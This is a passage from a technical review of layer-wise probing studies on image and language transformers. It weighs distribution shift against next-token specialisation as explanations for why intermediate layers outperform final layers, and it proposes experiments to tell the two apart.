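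The experiment by Odonnat and colleagues shows that accuracy can fall in the last layers without an autoregressive objective, but it doesn't separate distribution shift from specialisation. Fine-tuning on a dataset makes the network familiar with its images and also trains the last layer to predict the same labels as the probe, so both explanations predict that peak accuracy will move to the end of the network. The researchers also had no direct measure of shift, and instead ordered the datasets by accuracy after fine-tuning, which could reflect how hard each dataset is.

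Four of the five researchers then ran a much larger study, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, with 15 image models and 18 datasets. For a cleaner test, they trained probes on normal CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on corrupted versions. The best depth moved towards the input as the corruption got worse, which mismatched labels can't explain because the labels and the network stayed the same. However, the shift in this test is between the probe's training and test images, while most probing studies use the same kind of data for both.

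The same study reports that choosing the best place to probe improves accuracy more on datasets where final-layer probes make more errors (rank correlation 0.87). This is partly because a dataset with 99% accuracy has only one point left to gain. The pattern can reverse when the gain is measured as a share of the errors. For the ViT with 307 million parameters, probing at the best location removes about 53% of the errors on flowers but only 9% on Infograph, a much harder dataset of infographics.

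Autoregression also looks less important in this larger sample. Probing at the best location removed 15.7% of the errors for ViT, 12.1% for DINOv2, 10.8% for AIMv2 (a successor to AIM) and 7.6% for DINOv3. If autoregressive training caused the fall, AIMv2 should have gained the most. But in AIMv2 a separate decoder makes the predictions, so training may do little to specialise the encoder that researchers probe. The study describes its findings as observational and notes that the model families differ in architecture, objective and data, whereas the earlier paper claimed to have found the primary cause.

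Distribution shift is harder to apply as an explanation for language models. Their pretraining data already include many reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries, yet intermediate layers often beat the last one on similar texts. The larger study also covers nine language models, but it analyzes transfer difficulty only for the image models.

### Which part of a layer to probe

Researchers usually probe the output of a whole layer, after it has added its updates to the residual stream. Both studies also probed points inside each layer. Probes did particularly well on the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward network and on the *activation* inside that network, which is the vector after the first matrix has expanded it and the nonlinear function has been applied.

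The table shows the best accuracy that Odonnat and colleagues found at any depth for each point.

| Dataset | Layer output | Normalised input to feed-forward network | Feed-forward activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 89.2% | 89.5% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.6% | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Sketches | 33.0% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
| Motion blur | 67.8% | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Speckle noise | 59.8% | 60.0% | 63.4% |

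They recommend the activation when the shift is strong and the normalised input when the shift is weak or unknown. The activation has four times as many coordinates as the layer's output, which may partly explain its advantage with a linear probe.

The two studies disagree about depth. In the first, the activation's accuracy fell sharply in the final layers when the shift was strong. The second recommends the final layer's activation as a fixed choice for images, and found that it beat the final layer's output in 63.7% of 270 combinations of model and dataset. The first study used the CLS token of a single model, while the second averaged over image patches in 15 models, and either difference could contribute to the disagreement.

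For language models, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* recommends probing the normalised input at 60% of depth. Averaged over nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, this beat probing the final layer's output by 2.4 points on 24 classification tasks. Most of the improvement came from probing the normalised input instead of the layer's output, since probing the output at 60% of depth gained only about 0.5 points, and one model lost 1.1.

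Normalisation may help because the readout averaged the token vectors, and a few unusually long vectors can dominate an average. But vector length doesn't explain why accuracy falls in the last layers, because even after normalisation, accuracy peaked between 50% and 70% of the way through the network and was lower at the final layer in all nine models.

### Training a model for embeddings

If the last layers do badly because they serve next-token prediction, training a model to produce good text vectors should move peak accuracy towards the output. The evidence is mixed. LLM2Vec, which is Llama 3 after such training, still did better at an intermediate layer than at its final layer on every task in the 2024 comparison described earlier. The gap was smaller than for Pythia or Mamba, but the comparison has no figure for Llama 3 before the extra training. In the curves of Batra and colleagues,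 the gap was larger for sentence transformers than for ordinary encoders, contrary to the prediction.

Rizwan and colleagues provide some support, since their embedding models lacked the mid-network dip of the other models, so the extra training seems to have changed the shape of the curve.

With the normalised input at 60% of depth, Gemma 3 12B matched EmbeddingGemma, a model that Google derived from Gemma 3 to produce text vectors. The middle of the original model may therefore already contain much of what embedding training makes available at the output. This indirect comparison is only suggestive, though, because EmbeddingGemma is far smaller.

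### What specialisation changes for the four hypotheses

Specialisation is compatible with any of the four hypotheses, but it leaves each of them with less to explain. For example, if the last layers replace some meaning with details about the next token, that is enough to explain the middle layers' advantage, even without the richness hypothesis's assumption that those layers are unusually rich in meaning. RankMe probably wouldn't detect this replacement, because the next-token details also spread the vectors over many directions.

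The task-aligned features hypothesis fits the fall in accuracy most closely, since a layer specialised for next-token prediction may suit other tasks less well. Under this hypothesis, researchers can predict before training a probe that accuracy should fall most for labels that have little to do with the next token.

Compression is difficult to separate from specialisation in existing data. Prompt entropy rises again near the output, in the same layers where next-token predictions improve fastest, so a fall in probe accuracy there could come from either change. The rise in entropy may also have no effect on the probe, because it happens largely as the massive activation stops dominating the other vectors.

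Wang and colleagues' version of the capacity hypothesis already relies on specialisation. If they are right about the late peak in intrinsic dimension, FEPoID works partly by avoiding the layers that the training objective has reshaped.

### Telling a better middle from a worse end

If the middle layers have a special property, accuracy should peak around them and fall as the property fades. Accuracy should instead level off once the model has computed the feature, then drop near the output, if the last layers cause the decline. Cheng and colleagues found mostly level accuracy curves after the initial rise, and Kunz and Kuhlmann found that most gains come in the first three layers of BERT. Both results weaken the case for a special property in the middle layers, but the curves vary too much between studies to decide between the two explanations.

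Retraining only the last layers would be a much better test. One could freeze the first 20 layers of a 32-layer decoder and train the other 12 to give paraphrases similar vectors, then train new probes on every layer to detect something other than paraphrase, such as whether a statement is true. The vectors up to layer 20 would be unchanged, so the middle layers would keep whatever special property they have. If accuracy no longer fell in the last layers, the original training objective must have caused the fall. If it still fell, the cause would be something the new objective didn't change.

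This experiment needs a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of extra next-token training, to rule out an effect of training alone. The new objective must not use the probe's labels, because the last 12 layers would then become part of a larger probe. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Odonnat and colleagues retrained the whole network on the probe's labels, which changed the middle layers too.

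A test that needs less compute keeps the model fixed and changes the labels. One set of probes could predict whether the next token is a punctuation mark, and another could predict the topic of the text from the same hidden states. If specialisation is the cause, the first set should keep improving up to the final layer while the second gets worse. If both peaked at the same middle layer, the training objective would be a poor explanation.

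Researchers could run a similar test of distribution shift on Pythia, because its training data are public. They could probe for topic on passages from that data and on comparable passages written later. If accuracy fell equally in the last layers for both, unfamiliar data could not explain the drop.
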